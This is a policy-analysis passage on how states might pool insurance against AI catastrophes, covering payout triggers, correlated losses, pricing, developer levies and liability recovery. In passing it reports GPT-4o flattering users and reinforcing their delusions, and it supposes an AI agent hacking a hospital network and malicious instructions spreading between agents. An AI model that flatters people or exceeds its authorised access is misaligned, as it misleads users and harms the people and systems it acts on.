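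Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Health care lost $1.94 billion of that, finance $1.15 billion and airlines $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Insurers paid for only a small part. Business interruption cover usually starts after 4 to 12 hours, and many companies had recovered by then. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) put the insured loss at $300 million to $1 billion.

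Applied to that day, the candidate triggers would have done the following:

| Trigger | Would it have paid? | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of outage at a cloud provider | No | – | – |
| Index of AI losses | No | – | – |
| Index of all cyber losses | Only with a low threshold | After insurers had reported their claims | Whoever had bought the cover |
| Deaths | Almost certainly not | – | – |
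| Disabled services, any cause | Probably | Within days or weeks | Governments in the pool |
| Expert panel | If category 3 was enough | About a month | The government, in Britain's case |
| Court judgment | Not for years, if ever | After trial and appeals | Companies that sued and won |

The CrowdStrike event did not meet the Cumulus Re bond's cloud trigger because the cloud stayed up, as Jonathan Hatzor, who runs Parametrix, pointed out in Artemis' *CrowdStrike event can build more confidence in cyber cat bonds*. Adding CrowdStrike to the bond's list of named providers might not have helped, because its service delivered the update normally and the update then broke customers' machines. A contract that measured only whether CrowdStrike's own servers were running could have shown no outage.

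The loss index would have led to arguments. Early estimates of the insured loss ran from $270 million, the low end of the insurer Coalition's range (Carrier Management (2024)), to $1.4 billion, the high end of CyberCube's. PCS declared a cyber catastrophe, so a bond with a $250 million threshold would probably have paid. With a $500 million threshold, it would have been unclear for some time whether the bond would pay. Moody's expected the final figure to take a long time because policies differ so much.

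No cyber catastrophe bond seemed likely to pay either. Analysts put Beazley's loss at $80 million to $120 million, and its bonds were thought to start paying at $500 million (Artemis). The bonds are meant for much worse events, which suggests how bad a failure would have to be to trigger a payout.

When the CrowdStrike outage happened, Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre had not yet opened to the public. Insurance Day's *Cyber Monitoring Centre launches categorisation system* reported that the center would have put the outage in category 3, because it lacked the impact of a truly systemic event. The outage affected many organizations but did fairly little harm to each. A pool that paid from category 3 would have sent Britain money in about a month, while one that paid from category 4 would have sent nothing. Other countries would have needed their own panels to categorize the outage.

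The courts offered the least help. Delta Air Lines put its loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $500 million and hired a lawyer within weeks to seek compensation (Gorelick 2024). CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits. Even if Delta had won in full, a government whose hospitals were disrupted would have received nothing from the ruling.

Only the count of disabled services would likely have gotten cash to governments within weeks. But the figure of 8.5 million computers came from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, so a pool would do better to count canceled flights or closed hospitals, which outsiders can check.

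### Ignoring the cause

The count of disabled services would have worked because it doesn't depend on what went wrong. This is very attractive for AI, because investigators may never establish that a model helped plan an attack or make a pathogen. CyberCube's report adds that AI blurs the line between malicious and accidental acts, on which cyber policies often depend. In the CrowdStrike outage, some companies had cover for an attack but not for an error (S&P Global). If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network because of sloppy training, it is not obvious whether this is an attack or an error.

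The drawback is that the pool then insures far more than AI. Class A of the World Bank's pandemic insurance, which covered flu and coronaviruses, had a modelled average loss of 3.57 percent a year. A pool that offered $1 billion of cover on the same terms would expect to pay out about $36 million a year for natural epidemics alone. If AI-assisted pathogens added a 0.1 percent chance each year of a full payout, a number chosen only for illustration, the expected annual payout would rise by $1 million. About 97 percent of the premium would then pay for natural epidemics, and AI developers would have good reason to refuse to fund the pool.

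The pool could exclude natural epidemics, but then somebody would have to prove where the virus came from before anyone received money, which is the kind of dispute the trigger was meant to avoid. Governments argued for years over the origin of COVID-19.

The trade-off is better for computer failures. A trigger based on disabled hospitals and payment systems would also pay for faulty updates, ordinary hacking and perhaps damaged cables. These are more common than AI catastrophes, so covering them would raise the price. But they do the same kind of harm to the same services, and a government needs the same help after any of them. AI failures are also becoming harder to distinguish from software failures, because AI now helps write so much software. It would be odd if the payout for a faulty update like CrowdStrike's depended on whether a person or an AI model wrote the code.

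So a pool might reasonably cover digital failures whatever their cause, but consider the cause of epidemics. It could also split the payment, sending a small sum within days once enough services had stopped, whatever the reason, and a larger one if a panel found that an AI system had played a substantial part. Reti and Weil's escrow also has two stages, but pays nothing until a court has ruled. No one has tried the split version for AI. The first payment would have to be small enough for members to afford after every outage like CrowdStrike's, and the second would still depend on a panel that both investors and governments trusted.

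## Whether countries' AI losses would spread out, and what cover would cost

If states agreed on a trigger, such as a count of disabled hospitals and payment systems, their pool would need enough money to pay every member that met the trigger in the same year. Whether pooling is worthwhile depends largely on the size of that sum.

The World Bank divides an insurance premium into four parts: the expected yearly loss, the cost of running the insurer, the cost of information about the risk, and the cost of capital, which is the price of having money ready for a bad year. Pooling doesn't change the expected loss. Most of the saving is on capital, and members get that saving only if they need payouts in different years.

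### Twenty states and one shock

Take an invented pool in which twenty states each buy $50 million of cover. Each state has a 2 percent chance a year of an AI disaster that pays out in full. The pool has promised $1 billion in total, and its expected payout is

20 × 2% × $50 million = $20 million a year.

If the disasters are independent, the chances look like this:

| States paid in the same year | Total payout | Chance in a given year |
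|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.8% |
| One | $50 million | 27.2% |
| Two | $100 million | 5.3% |
| Three | $150 million | 0.65% |
| Four or more | $200 million or more | 0.06% |

The pool has about a 0.7 percent chance of paying more than $100 million and a 0.06 percent chance of paying more than $150 million. Its 1-in-200-year payout, which has at most a 0.5 percent chance of being exceeded, is therefore $150 million. To insure twenty states to that standard, the pool needs enough capital to pay three of them.

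Now suppose that every disaster hits all twenty states or none. The pool pays nothing in 98 years out of 100 and $1 billion in each of the other two. The expected payout is still $20 million a year, but the 1-in-200-year payout is the full $1 billion. The pool has to hold as much as its members would have held separately, so they save nothing on capital.

AI risk probably lies somewhere between these cases. Suppose half of each state's risk is local and the other half comes from a common shock that has a 1 percent chance each year of hitting every member at once. The pool would still need the full amount of capital, because that chance is twice the 0.5 percent a year that the pool may ignore under the 1-in-200-year standard.

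The standard also ignores losses rarer than one in 200 years. If the common shock has a 0.4 percent chance a year, and local disasters make up the rest of each state's 2 percent, the 1-in-200-year payout drops back to $150 million. The pool would still face a $1 billion bill once every 250 years on average, which would bankrupt it. So the capital requirement depends on whether the annual chance of a global AI failure is slightly above or below one in 200, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

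### What the weather pools save

Ciullo, Strobl and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing countries’ financial resilience through global catastrophe risk pooling*, used a measure that takes account of losses beyond the threshold. For each country, they calculated the average loss in years at least as bad as its own 1-in-200-year loss. They did the same for the pool as a whole, and compared the two:

diversification = 1 − (pool's average loss in its worst years ÷ sum of the countries' average losses in their own worst years)

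A score of zero means pooling saves no capital, and a score of 0.5 means the pool needs about half the capital its members would need separately. The invented pool scores about 0.85 if its disasters are independent and zero if it has the 1 percent common shock.

Real hurricane records are too short for this calculation, so the researchers simulated more than 90,000 storms and drew 10,000 years of losses from them. They then searched for the combination of countries that would give each pool the highest score:

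| | Pool as set up | Best mix within the region | Best mix worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean pool | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Pacific pool | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Both pools save about half the capital, then, and could save more than three-quarters by admitting members from other oceans.

In both the Caribbean and Pacific pools, one large member limits how much the pool can spread risk. Jamaica's average loss in the Caribbean pool's worst years is 94 percent of its average loss in its own worst years, so a terrible year for the pool is nearly always a terrible year for Jamaica. In the Pacific pool, the figure is almost 100 percent for Papua New Guinea, which the study counts as a member although it did not buy cover in the pilot. Adding small islands does little to dilute a risk that large, but adding distant countries does much more because no cyclone can strike both Jamaica and Vietnam.

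These results are for tropical cyclones only. Both pools also insure earthquakes, which don't follow the storm season, so their real scores may be higher. Using a different model and more hazards, the World Bank calculated that pooling cut the Pacific pilot's 1-in-250-year loss by 65 percent. It put the reduction at 52 percent for the African pool's first year, when that pool covered only drought in four countries.

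The World Bank also did the calculation globally, for low- and middle-income countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, East Asia and the Pacific, South Asia, and Europe and Central Asia. The 1-in-200-year loss for all four regions pooled together was about 45 percent lower than the sum of the regional losses. This reduction is in addition to whatever each region saves by pooling internally. The estimate is rough, because the modelling firm had to extrapolate for countries it did not cover and had no usable data for Africa.

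Adding members to a risk pool eventually stops lowering premiums. In one Asian country with more than 60 provinces, the first twenty to join a cyclone pool would capture 80 percent of the possible saving. Twenty states would therefore be plenty for an AI pool if their losses were unrelated, but even two hundred would be too few if they all depended on the same thing.

Drought gives a similar picture. Cuppari, Pavelsky and Characklis (2026), in *Global risk pooling mitigates financial risk from drought in hydropower-dependent countries*, designed policies for countries that get more than a quarter of their electricity from dams. They built an index for each from satellite data on rain, temperature, snow and vegetation. Only 15 of 56 countries had an index that tracked power generation well enough to use. For those 15, the yearly cost of protection over and above the expected payouts was as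 follows (the totals add up the study's figures for each country):

| Arrangement | Yearly cost above expected payouts |
|---|---|
| Each country keeps its own reserve | $224 million |
| Each country buys its own insurance | $146 million |
| The countries pool their insurance | $104 million |

The study's headline saving of 54 percent compares the first row with the last. Much of that comes from buying insurance instead of leaving money idle. Pooling by itself cuts the extra cost by 29 percent, but it lowers the whole premium by only about 9 percent because expected payouts stay at $301 million a year. The gains are also uneven, with pooling reducing Zambia's extra cost by 62 percent but that of Norway, by far the largest producer in the group, by only 11 percent.

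Even a 9 percent saving requires droughts that don't coincide. A dry year in Zambia is little help in predicting snowfall in Norway, and the distance between two countries is a fair guide to how far their weather losses will diverge, but it is a much worse guide for losses caused by software.

### Which AI harms would hit every member

Some AI disasters would affect only one country. A tax authority's AI system might corrupt its records, or a criminal might use a model to attack one national power company. For a small state, either could be as serious as a hurricane, and a pool could spread the cost among its members as it does for hurricanes. The larger disasters for which people want an international backstop would be harder to pool.

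Trout and colleagues list several ways in which one cause could produce many AI losses. Besides the three model providers that account for over 80 percent of business deployments, three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) supply roughly 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. Below is how these and other causes would affect a pool of states:

| Cause | Would it hit members together? |
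|---|---|
| A fault in one government's own system | No |
| An attack on one country's infrastructure | Usually not |
| A court ruling that widens developers' liability | Mainly within one legal system |
| A failure in one cloud region | Those that use that region |
| A faulty or withdrawn model | Every member that relies on it |
| A flaw in a tool or protocol that most AI agents use | Nearly all |
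| A malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent | Possibly all |
| An engineered pathogen | Probably all, over weeks or months |

A small example of a shared fault occurred in 2025, when OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable. Many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions, and the company reversed the change a week later. The update did not cause a catastrophe, but an ordinary product decision exposed users everywhere to the same fault.

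A model can also raise everyone's risk when it works as intended. Trout and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave it to operators of critical infrastructure so they could repair their systems. If a criminal had got such a model first, even a country that had never used AI would have been exposed, because its ministries run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else.

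The market shares may overstate how many losses would occur at once. Each provider runs several models that tend to fail in different ways. Most application developers keep a second provider on standby, according to Trout and colleagues, and companies repair flaws quickly. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that spread between agents, but none had caused a major loss when the report came out in July 2026. But model providers have a shorter record of reliability than the big cloud companies. Nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same few services, so a pool would have to survey its own members to estimate how often their agents would fail together.

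The invented pool shows how much such a survey could matter. Suppose the twenty states rely on three different providers, with seven states on each of two and six on the third. Each provider has an independent 1 percent chance a year of a failure that triggers payouts to all its users, and local disasters bring each state's total chance of a payout back to 2 percent. The 1-in-200-year payout is then $350 million, compared with $1 billion when all twenty share one provider. A pool for AI failures would therefore gain more from recruiting states that use different providers than from recruiting states on different continents. The benefit would shrink if the three providers all rented computers from the same cloud company.

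Leung and colleagues are more pessimistic about the private market. They test whether the failure of a shared model meets six standard conditions for insurability. It doesn't meet the independence condition, because all the model's customers suffer at the same time. Nor does it meet the affordability condition, because a premium that reflected the largest possible loss would be more than any buyer would plausibly pay. They suggest that a reinsurance pool could ease both problems. That seems too hopeful unless the pool's members depend on different models, because members that shared a model would all have losses at once. Fixed payouts do solve another problem they identify, that the maximum loss has no clear limit. The twenty-state pool can never owe more than $1 billion in a year if each state can claim its $50 million only once.

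### The weaknesses in cryptography

A discovery announced on December 5, 2026, comes close to a pure common shock, although nobody has reported a loss from it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

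They did not publish their methods or name the affected algorithms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already told journalists that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms "currently in use" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

If an attacker could exploit a weakness like this, using a different AI provider would be no protection, because banks, hospitals and ministries around the world rely on the same mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that these weaknesses have always existed, so an insurer could have studied decades of claims without finding any sign of them. Martin reports that the British agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. An insurer without such access would have kept selling cover at the old price.

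The announcement also gives some grounds for optimism, because the companies told the US government, and defenders have time to replace the vulnerable systems. Unlike hurricane damage, these losses could be prevented entirely if every country switched before an attacker worked out the method. But countries will switch at different speeds, and the slowest will probably be those with the least money and the fewest engineers, which are also the most likely customers for a sovereign pool. The shock might therefore spare the rich states and hit most of the pool's members together.

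### When the investments fall too

A pool can also lose money on its investments in the same event that produces the claims. AI spending accounted for more than one percentage point of American economic growth in 2025 by some estimates, and leading AI companies produced about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500 share index since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Trout and colleagues cite these figures to argue that no insurer could fully protect itself from a collapse in confidence in AI. Even an insurer that had sold no AI cover would lose money on the shares it owns.

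The older pools differ in how much investment risk they can take. The World Bank found that the Caribbean pool's board had wide freedom over its portfolio, while the British and German lenders to the African pool were very averse to losses. If the invented pool held $150 million, with 40 percent in shares, and an AI disaster cut share prices by 30 percent, the pool would lose $18 million, more than a third of one state's payout, just as the claims arrived. It could avoid this by holding only short-term government bonds, but it would then earn less in ordinary years and have to charge members more.

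Reinsurers and donors would still be exposed to a crash in AI shares. A catastrophe bond is safer in this respect because the money for the payout is already set aside. But the risk of a crash would raise the price of cover, because investors who already own many AI shares would want a higher return on a bond that loses money at the same time as those shares.

If one company's model failed and its customers moved to a rival, the rival's shares might rise. The greatest danger to investments would be an event that made governments and businesses distrust AI in general.

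### Losses in billions and trillions

Published loss estimates are far larger than any existing sovereign pool. The Caribbean pool, the largest of them by cover, had promised up to $1.8 billion in September 2026. The table compares the $1 billion promised by the twenty-state pool with some past disasters and future scenarios. Apart from Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, the figures come from Trout and colleagues, who took several of them from other researchers:

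| Event or scenario | Estimated loss | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, largest American companies only | $5.4 billion | 19% |
| AI catastrophe, direct damage only | $100 billion | 1% |
| Attacks of September 11, 2001, with lost output | $150 billion | 0.7% |
| Severe cyberattack, five years of lost output in North America and Europe | Trillions | Less than 0.1% |
| COVID-19, health-related losses in the United States | Over $10 trillion | Less than 0.01% |

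The scenarios show how the damage is likely to build up, although they are not forecasts and most of the estimates concern rich economies whose losses a pool of small states would never have to cover. The deaths and destroyed property of September 11 account for about $56 billion of the $150 billion. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers and a slower economy, and insurers made matters worse by withdrawing terrorism cover. A trigger that counted disabled services during the first week of an AI disaster would miss losses of this kind.

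Covering 1 percent of losses is not absurd for a sovereign pool, since the Caribbean pool covered even less of Jamaica's total losses from Hurricane Melissa. But Jamaica could then turn to lenders whose other borrowers were mostly unharmed. After a common shock, twenty governments with payouts covering 1 percent of their losses would be asking the same lenders for the rest in the same month.

### What the cover would cost

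The World Bank's minimum rates are $1.30 per dollar of expected payout for parametric insurance and $1.50 for catastrophe bonds. At those rates, $1 billion of cover with an expected payout of $20 million a year would cost $26 million a year as parametric insurance or $30 million as catastrophe bonds. If 20 states split this equally, each would pay $1.3 million to $1.5 million a year for $50 million of cover.

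Those rates are based on work from 2010 about natural disasters, and they suit a risk that insurers can spread. A rough calculation shows what happens when they can't. After expected losses, investors in Jamaica's 2026 catastrophe bond earn about 4.3 percent a year for having their money at risk. If the twenty-state pool had to pay the same rate on its capital, and running costs were zero, the yearly price would be

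expected payout + 4.3% × capital.

| How losses fall | Capital needed | Yearly price | Price per dollar of expected payout | Yearly price per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $150 million | $26 million | $1.30 | $1.3 million |
| In groups that share one of three providers | $350 million | $35 million | $1.70 | $1.7 million |
| Partly through a 1% common shock | $1 billion | $63 million | $3.10 | $3.1 million |

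The first row matches the World Bank's minimum for parametric insurance. In the last row, the states pay more than twice as much for the same average losses. Investors would probably demand more than 4.3 percent for AI risk, because they understand it much less well than hurricanes. The AI catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose have the same 2 percent expected loss and would cost 10 to 14 percent a year. At that rate, a state would pay $5 million to $7 million a year for $50 million of cover.

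All these prices depend on the guess that each state has a 2 percent chance of a disaster. If the true chance is 1 percent, a state that pays $3.1 million a year is paying over six times its expected payout. If it is 4 percent, the pool is charging too little.

Donors can lower premiums without reducing the risk. When the Caribbean pool was planning to expand into Central America, analysts estimated that buying reinsurance together would cut premiums for Honduras and Nicaragua by 27 percent. The saving rose to 41 percent if the countries also held joint reserves, but that estimate assumed donors would provide $50 million of starting capital. Donors could do the same for an AI pool, though a shock that hit many countries at once might use up the donated money in a single payout.

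### Borrowing instead

A state with a 2 percent yearly risk can expect to need its $50 million about once in fifty years. That allows a simple comparison of what each method would cost over the fifty years, ignoring inflation and the interest a state could earn by paying later:

| How a state obtains $50 million once in fifty years | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Its own reserve or a prearranged credit line, at the World Bank's rates | $50–100 million |
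| Parametric insurance, losses independent | $65 million |
| Ten-year loan at 6 percent, taken out afterward | $68 million |
| Ten-year loan at 12 percent, taken out afterward | $88 million |
| Parametric insurance with a 1% common shock | $155 million |
| Cover at the price proposed for AI catastrophe bonds | $250–350 million |

When countries' losses are independent, insurance costs about as much as a low-interest loan and doesn't add to the state's debt. But if a common shock can hit many countries in the pool at once, even a loan at 12 percent interest costs much less than insurance. Accounting for when payments fall due would favor loans further, because premiums start decades before the average disaster, while loans are repaid after it.

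Loans are cheaper here because the lender must have $1 billion available on the day of the disaster but expects to get it back. If every state suffers in the same year, they can't spread the cost among themselves, but they can still spread it over the following ten years. Borrowing therefore seems the better choice for most large or creditworthy states.

Heavily indebted states might not have that choice, because in a global panic lenders could refuse them or charge far more than 12 percent. Prearranged credit partly avoids this problem, but the amounts are small. The World Bank's 2017 terms capped its disaster credit line at 0.25 percent of GDP, so a country would have needed a $20 billion economy to borrow $50 million. An island with a $2 billion economy could have borrowed only $5 million.

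A pool could serve those states by capping its total payout. If the twenty states set the cap at $200 million a year, up to four members with separate local disasters could still receive $50 million each. In a common shock, all twenty would receive $10 million each, more than three times the average grant from the World Bank's pandemic facility. With a 1 percent annual chance of a common shock, the cap lowers the expected payout to about $12 million a year. If capital still costs 4.3 percent, the price falls from $63 million to about $21 million, or roughly $1 million per state. Each member would know its minimum payout in advance and could arrange credit for as much of the other $40 million as lenders would allow.

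## Who would join, who would pay, and what it would do to developers' care

Barbados pays premiums to the Caribbean pool because nobody is liable for the damage a hurricane does. Most of the AI disasters that an international pool might cover, however, would involve the product of an identifiable company. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) notes that only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe have the energy, chips, data, staff and capital to develop frontier models. Most of the people exposed live elsewhere. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls AI a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many" in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, with no shared rules on who is responsible for harm across borders.

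At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She said yes, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A pool funded by premiums from Barbados and its neighbors would instead make the potential victims pay to insure themselves against harm from AI companies' products.

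Moral hazard also works differently, because a developer can affect the likelihood of an AI disaster, while a government can't affect the likelihood of a hurricane. Whether a pool would make developers careless depends on whether it reduces what they would otherwise pay. If a member country such as Barbados can take its payout and still sue, the developer has as much to lose as before, but if the payout settles the country's claim against the developer, the pool in effect insures the developer for free.

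### Three sources of money

Premiums from exposed states would be the easiest funding to arrange, because twenty finance ministries could sign the contracts without asking the US or Chinese government. In the hypothetical twenty-state pool, $50 million of cover would cost each member roughly $1.3 million to $3.1 million a year, depending on how often members' losses coincide. A premium based on risk could reward a government for keeping a second AI provider on standby, or for making sure its hospitals can work without AI. But charging the exposed states is the least fair arrangement, and it gives developers no reason to be careful.

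AI-producing states could pay instead. They tax the developers' profits, and they have the most power to license developers or shut them down. The nuclear treaties already set part of each state's contribution by its reactor capacity, and data center capacity could be used the same way. A government that had to pay for damage abroad would have a reason to regulate at home. But its taxpayers would pay, and a developer would lose nothing unless the government passed the bill on. Legislators would also have to vote for spending on foreigners' losses. Tran recounts that governments argued over this when they negotiated the nuclear treaties. Cautious countries asked why they should pay for mismanagement elsewhere, and countries with little or no nuclear industry asked why they should share the cost of much larger and riskier industries.

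A levy on developers is the fairest of the three, since it charges the companies that create the risk and profit from it. Oil companies already pay for tanker spills this way. There are few frontier developers, so their home governments could collect a levy easily, though other governments would find it much harder.

### A levy worked through

Suppose the twenty-state pool needs $63 million a year, its price if a common shock has a 1 percent annual chance of hitting every member. Suppose also that there are three frontier developers with combined revenue of $100 billion. These figures are invented, as are the shares below. The pool could divide the bill by revenue or by the computing power that each developer uses to train its models:

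| Developer | Revenue | Share of computing power | Levy by revenue | Levy by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sells to everyone | $60 billion | 40% | $37.8 million | $25.2 million |
| B, sells to businesses | $38 billion | 40% | $23.9 million | $25.2 million |
| C, gives most models away | $2 billion | 20% | $1.3 million | $12.6 million |

The revenue levy comes to 0.063 percent, or 63 cents on every $1,000 of sales, which developers would hardly notice. But a levy for a fund large enough to pay $100 billion would be noticeable, taking 6.3 percent of their revenue at the same price per dollar of cover and 14 percent at the highest price that Reti and Weil suggest for AI catastrophe bonds.

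A revenue levy collects very little from developer C, even though C can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. A levy on computing power does charge C, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so, as Stauffacher warns, any fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. The levy would also tax safety research unless it exempted it.

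The rate also depends on someone being able to charge developers on their worldwide revenue, which the twenty states could not do. If they could tax only domestic sales, and those were 1 percent of the total, they would have to raise $63 million from $1 billion, a rate of 6.3 percent instead of 0.063 percent. Developers would probably add much of the levy to their local prices, so the members' own banks and hospitals would end up paying. Without help from the AI-producing states, the levy would again be largely a premium on the exposed states.

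A flat levy also does little for safety, because a careful developer pays the same rate as a careless one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) singles out compensation funds financed this way as the worst form of insurance for moral hazard. Its example is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout expects such funds to have no safety benefit and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation. This is a prediction from economic theory rather than a measured result, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

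### Why AI is not like vaccines

Tran starts from a gap in the law. Researchers and legislators have mostly tried to prevent AI harm, and have said much less about who compensates victims when prevention fails, particularly victims abroad. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's downloadable models, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether Meta owes them anything. A fault in the underlying model can also spread to many products in many countries, and each company's changes to the model make it harder to tell where the fault began.

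Private insurance can cover some harm from AI, but it works best where the harm is limited and foreseeable and the country has a mature insurance market. Many countries lack such a market, and their courts may struggle to handle a case against a foreign developer. Tran therefore thinks some form of pooled compensation that doesn't require proof of fault may be necessary.

The precedent is the compensation schemes that Covax, WHO and UNICEF set up during the COVID-19 pandemic for people harmed by the vaccines they supplied. Claimants did not have to show that a manufacturer had done anything wrong, and the schemes covered people in war zones and countries with weak courts. Manufacturers also benefited, because lawsuits in many countries might have slowed production.

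Tran accepts the no-fault part of this model for AI but doubts that the public should pay. Governments needed the vaccines urgently, and mass vaccination is a public good. Private companies build most AI for profit, and its benefits are not clearly a public good in the same sense. If governments pay for accidents, the public bears the losses while the companies keep the profits. Developers might then take less care, and governments might compete to attract them with weaker rules. Tran says that few scholars want the state to fund all AI compensation unless it is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits from it directly, for instance by deploying the system itself.

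This is a strong argument against paying developers' bills with public money, but a much weaker one against a pool that pays exposed governments. Barbadian taxpayers who insure their own hospitals are not protecting anyone's profits, as long as Barbados keeps its claim against the developer. Tran also suggests that a slow government response to an AI incident might do less damage than a slow response to a pandemic or a financial crash. That may be true of most incidents, but not of those an international pool would exist to cover, and Tran says elsewhere that attacks on critical infrastructure would demand an immediate, coordinated response.

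The other obstacle is political, because states would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, how much cover to require and whom to hold liable. If they copied the European nuclear treaties and required €700 million of private cover, countries with small insurance markets could not take part. Those treaties also put all liability on the reactor's operator, which is normally a large company. A similar rule for AI could put it on the company closest to the victim, which might be a startup with no money.

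Competition between the United States and China makes each of these disputes harder to settle. Both want to stay ahead, and differences in how open they are about their systems create mistrust. A government that puts national security and economic dominance first may also prefer to let other countries bear the cost of accidents. Tran does not propose an institution and sees only a limited chance for one. A disaster could be so fast and large that no government could handle it alone, which might push rivals to cooperate, as governments did through the IMF in past financial crises.

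### When insurance makes developers safer

Insurance gives the company that buys it less reason to be careful (moral hazard), but it also gives the insurer a reason to prevent losses. The insurer can inspect its customers, charge careless ones higher premiums, pay for safety research, or refuse cover until a customer fixes a problem. Trout's article is about when the insurer's effect on care is larger than the moral hazard.

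That can happen only if companies were taking too little care before they bought insurance. Trout gives several reasons to think frontier developers take too little. A company can't lose more than it owns, so one worth $50 billion that might cause $500 billion of harm has no financial reason to worry about the last $450 billion. Developers are racing for customers. Much of the benefit of one company's safety research goes to its rivals, and one company's disaster could ruin the reputation of them all. Founders also tend to be overconfident. These problems are most serious for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers will leave a developer over everyday product faults.

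Insurers must also work to make their customers more careful, and their record is mixed. Trout cites studies finding that insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have made them more careful. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on its findings. Nearly all the best-known successes involve mutual insurers, whose customers pay for one another's accidents.

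Trout compares two laws that would force AI companies to buy insurance:

| | Likely to achieve little | Likely to improve safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | A wide variety of harms, many of them small | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Insuring through a company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

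Ordinary insurers would probably not sell much more than $500 million of AI catastrophe cover. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and that it threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly if they don't.

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one, since cyber insurers have found it hard to tell which of their customers are safe. Trout admits the difficulty. But an insurer can still require particular precautions, and even a crude premium that rises with the size of a company's operations would discourage it from expanding too fast. In principle, a levy on revenue would also discourage this, but a levy of 0.063 percent would be far too small to do so.

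Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. Trout acknowledges that insurance handles some risks badly, including deliberate misuse, harm that takes decades to appear and harm with no clear cause. An attack with an engineered pathogen could involve both deliberate misuse and an unclear cause, so a mutual would probably do more to prevent software failures than bioterrorism.

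An international pool could make use of a mutual's inspections by replacing the flat levy with a surcharge on the premiums developers pay the mutual. If those premiums came to $200 million a year, a surcharge of 31.5 percent would raise the pool's $63 million. A developer whose premium rose after a bad inspection would automatically pay the pool more. This would work only if the law required the mutual to cover damage abroad. If its policies covered only American victims, the mutual would have no financial reason to prevent losses in Barbados.

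### Paying first and recovering the money later

The pool could also pay its members at once and then claim the money back from the developer. Insurers do this routinely after car accidents, and Spain did something similar after the *Prestige* spill. Recovery answers most of the moral hazard objection, because the developer still pays in the end. A pool would be harder to beat in court than a single small government, because it could hire specialist lawyers and bring twenty claims together.

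Recovery would not make the cover much cheaper, because expected payouts account for only $20 million of the twenty-state pool's $63 million yearly price. If the pool eventually recovered half of everything it paid out, the price would fall by 16 percent, to $53 million. The pool would still need the whole $1 billion on the day of the disaster, since a lawsuit can take ten years or more.

To recover anything, the pool would need several things from the law:

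1. **A basis for liability.** In most countries, a claimant would have to prove that the developer was negligent or its product defective. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable, which means liable without proof of negligence. A developer that released a model for download would answer for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from it for five years. The bill also bans liability waivers and forced arbitration.
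2. **The right to sue.** An insurer normally takes over its customer's claim only to the extent that it has paid for a real loss. A parametric payout is not tied to one, so members should assign their claims to the pool explicitly, and the government would have to prove its actual losses in court.
3. **A court that can reach the developer's money.** A Barbadian judge could rule against a Californian company, but an American court would have to enforce the ruling. A treaty could oblige it to.
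4. **A developer that can pay.** After a common shock, claimants everywhere would be competing for one company's assets. Compulsory insurance would help, up to its limit.

The nuclear treaties send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. If a faulty AI model harmed people in forty countries, there would be no single country where the accident happened. Courts in the developer's home country could most easily collect the money, but foreign victims would have to trust them to rule against a company of national importance.

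Recovery would probably fail in some of the worst cases. If an unknown criminal used a Chinese model that anyone can download, an American strict liability law would be of little use unless the developer had assets in the United States.

### What governments accepted in November 2026

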